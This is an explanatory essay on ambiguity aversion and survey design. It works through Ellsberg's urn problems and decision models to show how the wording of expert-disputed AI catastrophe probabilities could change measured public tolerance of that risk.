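# Ambiguity Aversion and Stated Tolerance for AI Catastrophe Risk

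## Known risk, unknown probability and the question of what people would accept

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for a risk with known odds over a risk whose odds are vague, disputed or missing, when the two are equally large on average. Economists have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly by offering people bets on coloured balls. It matters for surveys about artificial intelligence because some researchers want to find out how much danger the public would accept in return for the possible benefits of advanced AI, which eventually requires putting a probability on that danger. Experts have not agreed on one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, considers it effectively zero; *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) starts from that gap. In *Views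 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

*Stated tolerance* is the chance of catastrophe that a person says they would accept in return for a described benefit. It differs from a belief about how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny can still refuse to accept it, and someone who thinks it is large can accept it because the benefit is a cure for their child's disease. Most polls on AI danger measure beliefs or worries. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, respondents used a 0–100% slider to estimate the probability that AI would lead to human extinction in the next decade or two, then chose whether society should speed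 up AI progress, keep its pace, slow it or pause it. Even together, the two answers don't show how high the probability would have to be before a given respondent wanted to slow down.

Researchers who ask about tolerance can describe the probability in four ways. Suppose the average estimate is 10%. They can present 10% as the agreed chance, which makes the danger a *known risk*. They can give a *range*, with all sources agreeing that the chance lies between 1% and 19%. They can describe *expert conflict*, in which half the experts put the chance at exactly 1% and the other half at exactly 19%. Or they can say that nobody knows the chance and give no number, which is the *unknown probability* description. Every description except the first leaves some *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about the probability itself.

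### Two ways to ask

The *gamble question* asks respondents whether they would accept AI with a stated benefit and a stated chance of catastrophe, such as 10%. The description of the probability is part of the offer. If "10%" is replaced with "between 1% and 19%", respondents face a different gamble, although the benefit and the average risk are the same. If enough people answer differently, the survey's estimate of public tolerance will change because of the wording.

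A *threshold question* asks respondents for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for a given benefit. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, calculated such thresholds for a planner who weighs everyone's welfare and can adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of human extinction. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the highest acceptable risk was 35% if extra consumption loses its value slowly as people get richer, and 4.9% or 1.9% if it loses value faster. The two low figures rise to 29% and 26.5% if AI also halves the death rate.

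In a threshold question, respondents state the highest risk they would accept. That number is a known risk by construction, so answering requires no expert estimate. Interpreting the answer, however, requires comparing it with an estimate of the actual danger, which experts may dispute. Suppose a respondent's threshold is 11%. If everyone agreed that the danger was 10%, the analyst could record an acceptance. If half the experts say 1% and half say 19%, the obvious approach is to average the figures to 10% and again record an acceptance. Averaging brings back the ambiguity that the question excluded and makes it harder to see, because it assumes that the respondent would treat a disputed 10% exactly like an agreed one. That may be true, but the respondent was not asked.

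The answer format also matters. On a slider with 1% steps, like the one in the 2024 survey, a person whose real limit is one in a thousand would have to choose between 0% and 1%, which are very different answers about extinction.

The way a risk is described can change only some people's answers. Someone who would refuse any chance above zero will refuse the agreed 10%, the range and the conflict alike, while someone with a threshold of 30% should accept all three, however much they dislike vagueness, because even the highest figure given is within their limit. As long as people believe the risk lies within the stated limits, the description can change the answers only of those whose thresholds also lie within them, and its effect on a survey's headline percentage depends on how many such people there are. If the range is as wide as the experts' actual disagreement, from about zero to 99%,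 nearly everyone's threshold lies within it.

### Ellsberg's two problems

People may not treat a disputed 10% probability the same as an agreed 10%. One reason to think so comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the American research institute RAND. His *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described two betting problems in which most people choose in a way that no single set of probabilities can explain.

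The *two-urn problem* uses two urns with 100 balls each, all red or black. Urn I holds anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls, and the bettor does not know how many. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour, which the bettor has been able to confirm. The bettor names a colour, someone draws a ball at random, and the bettor wins $100 if the colour is right and nothing otherwise. Within either urn, most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black. Ellsberg then asked which urn they would rather use for a bet on red, and which for a bet on black. The majority preferred Urn II both times.

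No single probability can explain both choices. Let *r* be the bettor's probability of drawing red from Urn I. The red bet on Urn II wins with probability 1/2, so preferring it to the red bet on Urn I means that *r* is less than 1/2. Preferring the black bet on Urn II means that the probability of drawing black from Urn I, 1 − *r*, is also less than 1/2, so *r* would also have to be more than 1/2, which is impossible. The bettor's caution, wealth or need for $100 can't explain the choices either, because all the bets have the same two payoffs, and anyone who prefers $100 to nothing should want whichever bet has the higher chance of winning.

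The *three-colour problem* produces the same result with a single urn. The urn holds 90 balls: 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The bettor chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
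| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people most often choose I over II and IV over III. Choosing I over II means that black seems less likely than red, so its probability is below 1/3. Choosing IV over III means that "black or yellow", which has a probability of exactly 2/3, seems likelier than "red or yellow", so the probability of yellow must also be below 1/3. But the two probabilities must add up to 2/3, which is impossible if both are below 1/3. These choices also violate the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms with which the statistician L. J. Savage justified reasoning by personal probabilities. It holds that a payoff common to both options should not affect the choice between them. Bets III and IV are the same as bets I and II except that yellow pays $100 instead of nothing. Yellow pays the same on both bets in each pair, yet changing its payoff reverses these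 people's preference between red and black. People who choose II and III also violate the principle, and economists call them ambiguity seeking.

Ellsberg's own evidence was informal. He put the questions to people he knew and drew on one earlier, nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman. Laboratory work since then has confirmed the pattern, and *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews that work. Savage himself made the usual choices when Ellsberg tested him. Researchers still disagree about whether those choices are a mistake or a sensible reaction to missing information.

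Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a feature of a person's information that is separate from how likely an event seems. He said it depended on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'" of that information. A person can gather all the available evidence, settle on a best estimate, and still ask how much the estimate is worth. Ellsberg expected ambiguity to be high where information was scanty or unreliable, and added that it could be high even with plenty of information if opinion and evidence conflicted. His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. AI catastrophe fits the case of conflicting opinion better than it fits the urn, because there are many estimates of its probability and they disagree. Nobody can settle the disagreement by counting, as they could with the balls in an urn.

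A little evidence may not remove ambiguity aversion either. Ellsberg supposed that the bettor had drawn one red and one black ball from Urn I, or two of each. The preference for Urn II did not change much.

The urns offered a prize, whereas AI risk is a chance of something terrible, so the payoffs must be reversed before the reasoning is applied to catastrophe. If the bettor instead loses $100 when the ball is red, ambiguity aversion still means preferring Urn II, but now because the bettor fears that Urn I may hold more than 50 red balls. An ambiguity-averse person therefore acts as if a vague chance were lower than its average when it is a chance of winning, and higher when it is a chance of losing. Whether people are ambiguity averse when the loss is severe and its chance is small is an empirical question that the urn problems do not settle.

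### Matching probability and the ambiguity premium

To be useful, a survey needs to measure how much someone dislikes vague odds. The standard measure is the *matching probability*, the known probability that a person finds exactly as good or bad as a given ambiguous one. For example, a person might be offered two versions of the same AI gamble, with the same benefit and the same catastrophe. In one, the chance of catastrophe is "between 1% and 19%", and in the other it is exactly 5%. Most people will presumably take the 5%. If that figure is raised to 15%, many will switch to the range. For those who switch, the matching probability is the figure in between at which they are indifferent between the two versions. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for similar points of indifference using a version of the three-colour urn (ten red balls, twenty black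 or white). They measured how large the known chance of red had to be before their subjects were indifferent between the known bet and the vague one.

For a bad outcome, the *ambiguity premium* is then the matching probability minus the average of the probabilities described. If "between 1% and 19%", which averages 10%, feels exactly as bad as a known 12%, the premium is two percentage points, so the person treats the vagueness as two extra points of risk. A premium of zero means ambiguity neutrality, and a negative premium means the person prefers the vague odds.

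A respondent who refuses an AI gamble with a 1% to 19% chance of disaster may think the benefit is not worth a 10% risk, or may think it is worth an agreed 10% risk but not a disputed one. A gamble question does not separate these reasons. The matching probability isolates the second, because both versions of the gamble carry the same benefit and the same disaster and differ only in the odds.

The matching probability also links the threshold question to the gamble question. Let *t* be the highest known risk a person would accept, and let *m* be their matching probability, the known risk they consider just as bad as a given ambiguous gamble. They should accept the gamble only if *m* is at most *t*, so an analyst who has both numbers can work out the answer to the gamble question without asking it. This assumes that people are consistent across the three comparisons, and they often aren't.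 Comparing thresholds with expert estimates in a survey requires the same assumption and a stronger one, that *m* equals the plain average of the estimates.

### From a range to a single number

Several models predict the matching probability. The oldest in wide use is *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. As Machina and Siniscalchi describe it, a person with too little information to settle on one probability considers a set of them, works out how good each option would be under each one, and judges the option by its worst result.

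In the three-colour problem the set contains every division of the 60 balls. If $100 counts as 1 and nothing as 0, a bet's value is its chance of winning. Bet I is worth 1/3 whatever the division. Bet II is worth 0, because in the worst case there are no black balls. Bet III, which loses only on black, is worth 1/3, because in the worst case all 60 are black. Bet IV is worth 2/3 whatever the division. The bettor therefore prefers I to II and IV to III, as most people do. These preferences no longer contradict each other because the bettor doesn't hold a single belief about the urn, but assumes no black balls when betting on black and 60 when betting against it.

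Judging everything by the worst case is extreme, and the *worst-case-weight model* (economists call it α-maxmin) softens it. The person puts a weight *a* on the worst probability in the set and the remaining 1 − *a* on the best one. Apply it to an AI gamble in which the chance of catastrophe lies between a low figure *l* and a high figure *h*. Count the benefit without catastrophe as 1 and the catastrophe as 0, so that a known risk *p* has a value of 1 − *p*. The worst case in the range is worth 1 − *h* and the best case 1 − *l*. The weighted value is

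a(1 − h) + (1 − a)(1 − l) = 1 − [a·h + (1 − a)·l].

A known risk of *m* is worth 1 − *m*, and the two are equal when

**m = a·h + (1 − a)·l.**

With *a* = 1, the maxmin case, the matching probability is *h*, the top of the range. With *a* = 0.5 it is the midpoint, and the person is ambiguity neutral. The ambiguity premium is (*a* − 0.5) times the width of the range, so it doubles when the width doubles. For someone with *a* = 0.6, the premium is 0.2 percentage points for a range of 9% to 11% and 1.8 points for a range of 1% to 19%.

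Two features of this model deserve some suspicion. It uses only the ends of the range, so the distribution of expert estimates between them has no effect. The choice of which experts to include also largely determines the result. If the range is built from the most extreme opinions about AI, zero and 99%, even a neutral person has a matching probability of 49.5%, about three times the mean estimate in the 2023 survey of researchers and ten times the median.

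Machina and Siniscalchi also warn that the weight *a* cannot in general be read as a person's dislike of ambiguity, because choices alone do not separate it from the set of probabilities the person has in mind. A matching probability of 11.8% for "between 1% and 19%" might come from someone who believes the stated range and has *a* = 0.6. But a survey cannot control what range respondents believe, so the same answer might equally come from someone who considers only the worst case but doubts the high estimates and takes the real range to stop at 11.8%. Ellsberg's proposal can also produce this number. He suggested mixing a best estimate with the worst case that still seems reasonable, weighted by one's confidence in the estimate. With a best estimate of 10%, a worst case of 19% and a confidence of 0.8, the result is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 19% = 11.8%.

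Some evidence on realistic values of *a* comes from *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), which analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided a budget among three assets, one paying off with a known chance of 1/3 and the other two with unknown chances. The best-fitting weight was tightly bunched just above 0.5, which means mild ambiguity aversion on average, but subjects differed. The worst-case-weight model better fitted the choices of 42.9% of them, and a model in which people have one fixed probability in mind better fitted those of 44.8%. The experiment involved gains in laboratory tokens, so the results are at best a rough guide to what people would do about catastrophe, but they suggest looking at small departures from 0.5 before looking at *a* = 1.

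The *smooth model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, takes in everything that lies between the ends of the range. It treats an ambiguous gamble as having two stages. In the first stage one of the candidate probabilities turns out to be the true one, and in the second the catastrophe happens or doesn't, with that probability. The person gives each candidate a weight, works out the expected utility under each, passes every one of these values through a function φ, and takes the weighted average:

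V = Σ wᵢ · φ(1 − pᵢ),

where *pᵢ* is the probability according to estimate *i* and *wᵢ* the weight on it. If φ is a straight line, the two stages collapse into one, only the average probability counts, and the person is neutral. If φ is concave, meaning that it bends downwards so that a fall in its input costs more than an equal rise gains, then a bad estimate hurts more than an equally distant good estimate helps, and the person is ambiguity averse. The bend is about not knowing which estimate is right. Ordinary risk aversion has already gone into the utilities.

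The economist Uzi Segal, who had proposed an earlier two-stage model in 1987, thought people keep the stages separate because they see the Ellsberg urn as a real two-stage lottery. An imaginary first draw fixes the urn's contents and an actual second draw picks the ball, so people feel no obligation to multiply the probabilities together, even though doing so is easy. Expert disagreement about AI could easily be read the same way, with the first stage determining which camp is right.

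### One person, one range, several answers

Suppose someone would accept a known risk of catastrophe of up to 11% in exchange for some benefit. If they are told only that the risk is between 1% and 19%, the midpoint is 10%, which is within their limit, but whether they accept it depends on how they respond to not knowing the exact probability.

In the worst-case-weight model, the matching probability with *a* = 0.5 is 0.5 × 19% + 0.5 × 1% = 10%. With *a* = 0.6 it is 0.6 × 19% + 0.4 × 1% = 11.8%, and with *a* = 1 it is 19%.

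In the smooth model, let φ(x) = −exp(−5x), and suppose a person gives equal weight to risk estimates of 1% and 19%. The expected utilities are 0.99 and 0.81. Applying φ gives −exp(−4.95), about −0.00708, and −exp(−4.05), about −0.01742, which average −0.01225. A gamble with a known risk has the same φ-value if its expected utility is −ln(0.01225)/5, or about 0.880, which corresponds to a risk of about 12.0%.

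| How the person treats "1% to 19%" | Matching probability | Ambiguity premium | Decision with a threshold of 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case weight 0.5 (neutral) | 10.0% | none | accept |
| Worst-case weight 0.6 | 11.8% | 1.8 points | refuse |
| Worst-case weight 1 (maxmin) | 19.0% | 9 points | refuse |
| Smooth model, φ(x) = −exp(−5x), half the weight on each end | about 12.0% | about 2 points | refuse |

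The same person, with the same 11% threshold and the same information, is recorded once as willing and three times as unwilling. Very little ambiguity aversion is needed to change the decision. It flips when *a* passes 0.56 or, in the smooth model, when the number in the exponent, set at 5 here, passes about 2.5. The 5 has no natural meaning because it depends on counting the benefit as 1 and the catastrophe as 0. Dembo and colleagues point out that in the smooth specification the strength of ambiguity aversion and the scale of utility enter only as a product, so they cannot be inferred separately from choices without some convention. Replacing the 5 with 20 raises the matching probability to 15.7%. As the number grows without limit, the matching probability approaches 19%, the maxmin answer.

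The worst-case-weight model must give the same answer for a range and an expert conflict with the same ends, but the smooth model need not. The 12.0% came from putting all the weight on the two ends, which is a natural way to hear "half the experts say 1% and half say 19%". Someone who hears "between 1% and 19%" may well spread the weight evenly over the range. With the same φ, the matching probability is then 10.7%, and the person accepts. Under the smooth model, the two descriptions can therefore lead one person to opposite decisions, without any special dislike of disagreement among experts.

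The models diverge much further when expert opinion is lopsided. Suppose nine experts estimate the risk at 1% and a tenth estimates it at 19%, for an average of 2.8%. In the smooth model, the matching probability is about 3.7%, well within the person's limit. If the survey reports only that "estimates range from 1% to 19%" and the respondent weighs the two ends, the matching probability is 10% or more. This case is realistic because estimates of AI catastrophe are lopsided, with the mean in the 2023 survey more than three times the median. A survey's wording would therefore determine which calculation respondents make.

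### What nobody has tested

All of this is prediction, because as of December 2026 no published experiment appears to have tested whether the way a probability is described changes how large a chance of AI catastrophe people say they would tolerate.

Some studies come close to this question. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge options whose features the researchers vary, in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It varied the perceived risks and benefits of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare to see what kind of regulation people wanted, but did not compare ways of stating a probability. Kestin and Soares asked people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for their own probability of extinction or severe disempowerment,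 and how confident they were in it. Confidence in one's own estimate is close to what Ellsberg had in mind, but the 89 people who answered both before and after the event were not representative of the public (their median estimate afterward was 70%), and they were asked what they believed, not what risk they would tolerate. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Worried people may still accept the gamble, and the poll did not measure how many would.

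The evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere. Betting experiments measure matching probabilities most cleanly, but usually for modest sums that only the bettor wins or loses. Insurance is closer in one respect, since it covers serious losses with small probabilities, but people buy it to get rid of a risk they already have, whereas an AI survey asks them to take one on. Economists who estimate the value of environmental protection have asked ordinary citizens about public hazards with vague odds, though those answers are as hypothetical as any about AI would be. Research on whether people will adopt AI tools of uncertain reliability involves the right technology but not catastrophic risk, since a tool that gives bad advice can be switched off and replaced.

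## The case for giving respondents one probability

The simplest design gives each respondent a single probability, as in "Suppose the chance of catastrophe were exactly 10%. Would you accept it in return for this benefit?" A threshold question also uses a single probability, but the respondent supplies it. A defender of this design can claim that vagueness about the probability of a single event should make no difference to a sensible person. They can also claim that a known risk is the most useful thing to ask about, even if vagueness does make a difference to real people. The second claim is much easier to defend and does not depend on the first.

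### Why vagueness should average out

Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concluded that he should buy now, without knowing who will win. The principle applies only if the choice does not influence the event. An AI survey meets this condition, since a respondent's answer has no effect on which experts are right.

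Together with Savage's other axioms, the principle implies that a person chooses as if they had attached one probability to every event, including the event that the pessimists are right about AI. Such a person can handle disagreement among experts by averaging their estimates, weighted by the credence given to each. Suppose one box of 100 tickets contains 1 black ticket and another contains 19, a black ticket means catastrophe, and a fair coin decides which box the ticket is drawn from. All 200 tickets are equally likely to be drawn and 20 are black, so the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the same as with a single box of 100 tickets containing 10 black ones. Someone who gives equal credence to optimists who say 1% and pessimists who say 19% is in the same position, and has no more reason to fear this 10% than a 10% that all the experts agree on.

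The average is enough here because the catastrophe can happen only once, so there is a single draw. If society had to run the same gamble twice, the spread of estimates would also matter. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19% with a known risk of 10% each time, but about 18.2% with the two boxes if the coin picked one box for both draws, so the disputed risk would be slightly better.

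Some people who make Ellsberg's choices also wrongly treat a two-stage chance differently from the equivalent single-stage one. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) call this "simply a mathematical mistake". They note that experimental results differ on how closely the mistake is linked to ambiguity aversion, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Plans that people cannot keep

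A more probing argument against ambiguity aversion concerns what happens when information arrives partway through a decision. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, collected several examples, most of them based on Ellsberg's three-colour urn. With Ellsberg's numbers (30 red balls, and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportion), the main example runs as follows.

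Someone who judges every bet by its worst case prefers a $100 bet on "black or yellow", which wins on exactly 60 balls out of 90, to a $100 bet on "red or yellow", which might win on only 30. Now suppose the organiser draws the ball and says whether it is yellow before the person has to choose between red and black. If it is yellow, they win either way. They had planned to choose black if it wasn't, but once yellow is ruled out, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so they choose red and end up with the "red or yellow" bet they rejected at the start.

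A person who foresees this would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow. If they value money in proportion to its amount, they would pay the organiser up to $33 not to tell them, because the bet they want is worth $67 in the worst case and the bet they would end up with is worth $33. A person who doesn't foresee it does worse. They will pay a small fee to enter the game, planning to bet on black, but then bet on red. They end up with the "red or yellow" bet minus the fee, when they could have had the same bet for free.

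A person can solve this problem by sticking to the plan through willpower, but then money already spent affects their choices. Suppose they start with a bet that pays nothing on yellow, and can pay a fee to make it pay $100 on yellow as well. If the fee is $30, they pay it, and then bet on black if the ball turns out not to be yellow. If the fee is $34, they decline, and then bet on red if the ball is not yellow. When they choose between red and black, the two situations differ only in whether they have paid the fee, which is a sunk cost of the kind economists teach first-year students to ignore.

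Al-Najjar and Weinstein judge a choice rational if people still stand by it after someone explains its consequences without adding new facts. They think anyone who had these examples explained to them would be embarrassed. They attribute Ellsberg's pattern to a habit that serves people well when an opponent can rig the odds, and that people carry over to urns nobody has rigged. An experiment that Camerer and Weber (1992) describe in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences* provides some evidence against this explanation, because subjects who said the urn could not be biased against them still avoided it.

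### Two replies

The journal *Economics and Philosophy* printed the critique in 2009 alongside several replies. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, the economist Marciano Siniscalchi agreed that nobody should pay for a bet they could have had free, but not that refusing information is irrational. He noted that the sure-thing principle is equivalent to two properties together, that a choice depends only on what can still happen and that people carry out the plans they made. Anyone with Ellsberg's preferences violates the principle, so they must also violate at least one of these properties. People who consider only what can still happen will sometimes be unable to trust their later selves to follow the better plan, and not receiving information can help them keep to it. The information is still useful to them, but the harm from abandoning the plan outweighs its benefit. Siniscalchi also wrote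 that the embarrassment the critics described was their own and that he did not share it.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue against the averaging itself. They describe a government deciding whether to attack a country suspected of building nuclear weapons. Its experts disagree, and the best decision at a probability of 90% differs from the best decision at 20%. They think it would be irrational to pick 90% just because the axioms require some number, and then act as if that number were known. Savage's axioms require only that beliefs be consistent with each other, so someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can believe it for life without violating them. They argue that rational beliefs must also be based on evidence, and that where the evidence doesn't yield a number, admitting that may be more rational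 than inventing one. They concede that the alternatives, such as planning for the worst case or staying with the status quo, are not perfectly rational either.

I don't think either side has a conclusive argument. Nehring (2009) took a position between them in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*. The paper agreed with the critics that the existing models had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices were rational, and proposed that people facing ambiguity should look for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity.

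The refusal of information matters less for the AI gamble than the urn suggests, because it depends on news that turns a known chance into a vague one, as the news about yellow does. Suppose a respondent would accept a known risk of up to 11% but refuses the gamble because half the experts say 1% and half say 19%. If research settled which half was right, they would accept at 1% and still refuse at 19%. They can only gain from the research, so they have no reason to avoid it, however much they dislike ambiguity. Gilboa and his co-authors object to adopting a made-up probability as one's belief. Their objection applies fully to AI, where experts disagree and the decision depends on whom one believes, but it does not apply to a respondent who says what they would do *if* the chance were 10%, because that respondent has not adopted 10% as a belief.

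### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, answered Ellsberg in 1961 by proposing that a person betting on the urn with unknown contents flip a fair coin, choosing red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. Whatever colour is drawn, the coin had an even chance of matching it. The unknown urn therefore offers a 50% chance of winning, the same as the urn with 50 balls of each colour, and anyone who would pay extra to use the known urn is wasting money.

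Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people find the coin argument convincing. Their known urn held 49 white balls and 51 red, and their unknown urn held 100 balls, each green or yellow. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow. A bet on white had a 49% chance of winning, while flipping a coin to choose between green and yellow had a 50% chance, so betting on white was strictly worse. Half of the design added a fourth option, in which a third party flipped the coin and the experimenter placed the matching bet for the subject. Some subjects also watched short videos, one explaining the coin argument and one explaining why each side of the coin still leaves the odds unknown.

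| | Bet on white, no videos | Bet on white, after both videos |
|---|---|---|
| No coin option | 45% (26 of 58) | 58% (35 of 60) |
| Coin option offered | 37% (20 of 54) | 23% (13 of 56) |

When the experimenters offered the coin as an option, 55% of subjects chose it after watching both videos, against 26% without them. When subjects would have had to imagine the coin and follow its result themselves, the share choosing white was 58% with the videos and 45% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between that 58% and the 23% who chose white when offered the coin is unlikely to be chance, but Kuzmics and colleagues say they thought of that test only after seeing the data. The pattern fits a weakness they point out in Raiffa's argument. Once the coin has landed, the subject holds a bet on green with unknown odds, and an ambiguity-averse person will want to flip again, so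 the coin helps only people who can commit to its result. Even so, 23% of subjects chose white over a coin that someone else would flip for them, which none of the usual models of ambiguity aversion can explain.

Raiffa's argument fails for catastrophe for a simpler reason. The coin works because the urn offers two bets that cover each other, so whichever ball is bad for one is good for the other. A bet on AI going well would need a partner that paid out if the catastrophe happened, and nobody would be there to collect. The respondent can only flip between accepting the gamble and refusing it. Suppose again that they would accept a known risk of up to 11%, so that refusing is worth 0.89 on a scale where the benefit counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0. If the risk is somewhere between 1% and 19%, accepting is worth 0.81 in the worst case. Refusing is worth 0.89 whatever the true risk, so it gains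 nothing in the bad case to offset what accepting loses. Flipping is therefore worth 0.85 in the worst case, exactly halfway between accepting and refusing. It halves the chance of the benefit along with the risk, and the respondent still faces a vague chance of catastrophe, between 0.5% and 9.5%.

### Whether people think it is a mistake

If ambiguity aversion were a simple error, people should drop it once someone points it out. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether people still avoid unknown odds after reading the argument against doing so. As Camerer and Weber report it, they showed 49 students the three-colour problem with two written statements, one arguing for avoiding unknown odds and the other for the sure-thing principle. Most students found the first more compelling, and 80% then made choices that violate the principle. A later study with slightly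 different arguments found the same. Because the students in the 1974 experiment read both statements before choosing, it doesn't show how many would have changed their minds.

Camerer and Weber note that the statement in favor of the principle may have been poor, but that a more forceful one might get students to comply merely to please the experimenter.

Later work on the axioms for known risks is divided. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid subjects to say which axioms they wanted their decisions to follow, then showed them where their own lottery choices broke those axioms. Many revised their choices to fit. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) changed the design to remove a suspected bias. About a quarter of its participants broke an axiom in a way that allowed a clear interpretation, and nearly 70% of those violations were deliberate.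 Neither experiment was about unknown odds, so they bear on Ellsberg only by analogy. Together with the 1974 result, though, they make it hard to tell survey respondents that their dislike of vague odds is a mistake, because only some would disown it on reflection and many would not.

### An answer that outlasts the estimate

A known-risk threshold is useful whether or not ambiguity aversion is an error. Suppose a survey finds that a respondent would accept a risk of up to 11%. An analyst can compare that threshold with today's best estimate, say 5%, and compare it again if the estimate rises to 20% next year, without going back to the respondent. But if the respondent had only accepted a gamble with a risk "between 1% and 19%", and experts later narrowed the range to 5–15%, the analyst could not tell whether the respondent would accept the new gamble.

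Estimates of AI risk sometimes change quickly. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, about an hour of talk and questions raised respondents' average estimate from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Thresholds might shift just as easily, and nobody measured them at the event. But a question about thresholds doesn't ask what people believe about AI, so news about AI gives them less reason to change their answer.

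Thresholds are also easier to compare between people, because 11%, unlike vague wording, means nearly the same thing to everyone who says it. Camerer and Weber report that the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky told subjects a probability was "around .01" and asked whether it was above, below or exactly .01. Three quarters said it was above. For a probability around .9, nearly 60% said it was most likely below. So if a survey says that the danger is "around 1%" and people refuse it, some may be refusing what they take to be 2% or 3%. An analyst who reads the refusals as dislike of vagueness will overestimate that dislike. "Exactly 1%" prevents this misreading, at least among those who take the number at face value.

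### Which number

In a gamble question, the researcher has to choose the probability, and "the average of what experts say" could mean several different numbers. Suppose three experts give estimates of 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 18.4%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 2.9%. A respondent who would accept a risk of at most 11% would refuse the gamble at the arithmetic mean but accept it at the median or the geometric mean.

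| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18.4% | 5% | 2.9% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 90% | 31.7% | 5% | 3.6% |

Each rule for combining estimates is sensitive to different experts. The mean mostly follows the highest estimate and barely changes if the lowest is one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean is sensitive to that difference, and it is zero if any expert says zero. The median doesn't depend on how far the highest and lowest estimates are from the rest, so it is stable, but it also doesn't reflect how alarmed a minority is, even when they have good reasons.

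The geometric mean also has a technical defect. The three chances of *no* catastrophe (99.9%, 95% and 50%) have a geometric mean of 78.0%, which does not add up to 100% with the 2.9% chance of catastrophe. The usual repair is to take the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 3.6%.

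Savage's reasoning favours the mean. If each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, the two-box argument allows only 18.4%. But the equal weights are an assumption, and an important one when a single expert accounts for most of the result. The objection from Gilboa and colleagues applies here too, because nobody has evidence that the three are equally credible. A researcher who prints "18.4%" in a questionnaire has made a judgement that the respondent can't see.

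The real figures have the same problem. The 2023 survey of AI researchers put several differently worded questions about extinction to 2,778 people. The 5% median and 16.2% mean come from one of these questions, which 1,321 people answered and which set no deadline for the catastrophe. The respondent with an 11% threshold accepts the risk at the median and refuses it at the mean, so the answer depends on which average the questionnaire uses. Kestin and Soares also point out that AI has advanced considerably since the survey, and that researchers' answers may be biased in both directions. Researchers may rate the danger higher because they understand the technical difficulties, or think it manageable because they chose the career. A questionnaire that uses 5% or 16% today should state that the figure is three years old.

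### Respondents who do not believe the number

Another weakness of a gamble question is that people may not believe the stated figure. Someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of ending in disaster may, when told the chance is 10%, answer as if it were somewhere in between. If they weight the two figures equally, they are judging a 20% risk, and they refuse if the highest risk they would accept is 11%. They would also refuse if the stated figure were 1%, because they would then be judging a 15.5% risk. The researcher records a person who tolerates almost no risk, although they would accept up to 11%.

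The best reply is to present the figure as hypothetical. "Suppose the chance were 10%" doesn't require respondents to believe anything about AI, and researchers can give different people different figures. Suppose they randomly assign respondents to 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and find that 60%, 45%, 35% and 20% accept. Because the groups are alike on average, it must be that roughly 15% of the public would accept a 10% chance but not a 20% chance, and another 10% would accept a 5% chance but not a 10% chance. Anyone who later estimates the chance at 10%, by whatever method of averaging, can look up the share who would accept it. Researchers no longer have to choose between 5% and 16%, because they can include both.

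Random assignment doesn't make people believe the supposition, however. If many respondents mix in their own estimates, acceptance will fall less from one group to the next than it should, and the public will seem to barely care whether the risk is 1% or 20%. For experiments with vague odds, Camerer and Weber recommend asking subjects what they took the probability to be. Researchers could likewise ask people afterwards what chance they had in mind when they answered, and separately ask for their own estimate of the danger. If the two answers agree and both differ from the stated figure, the respondent was using their own estimate instead.

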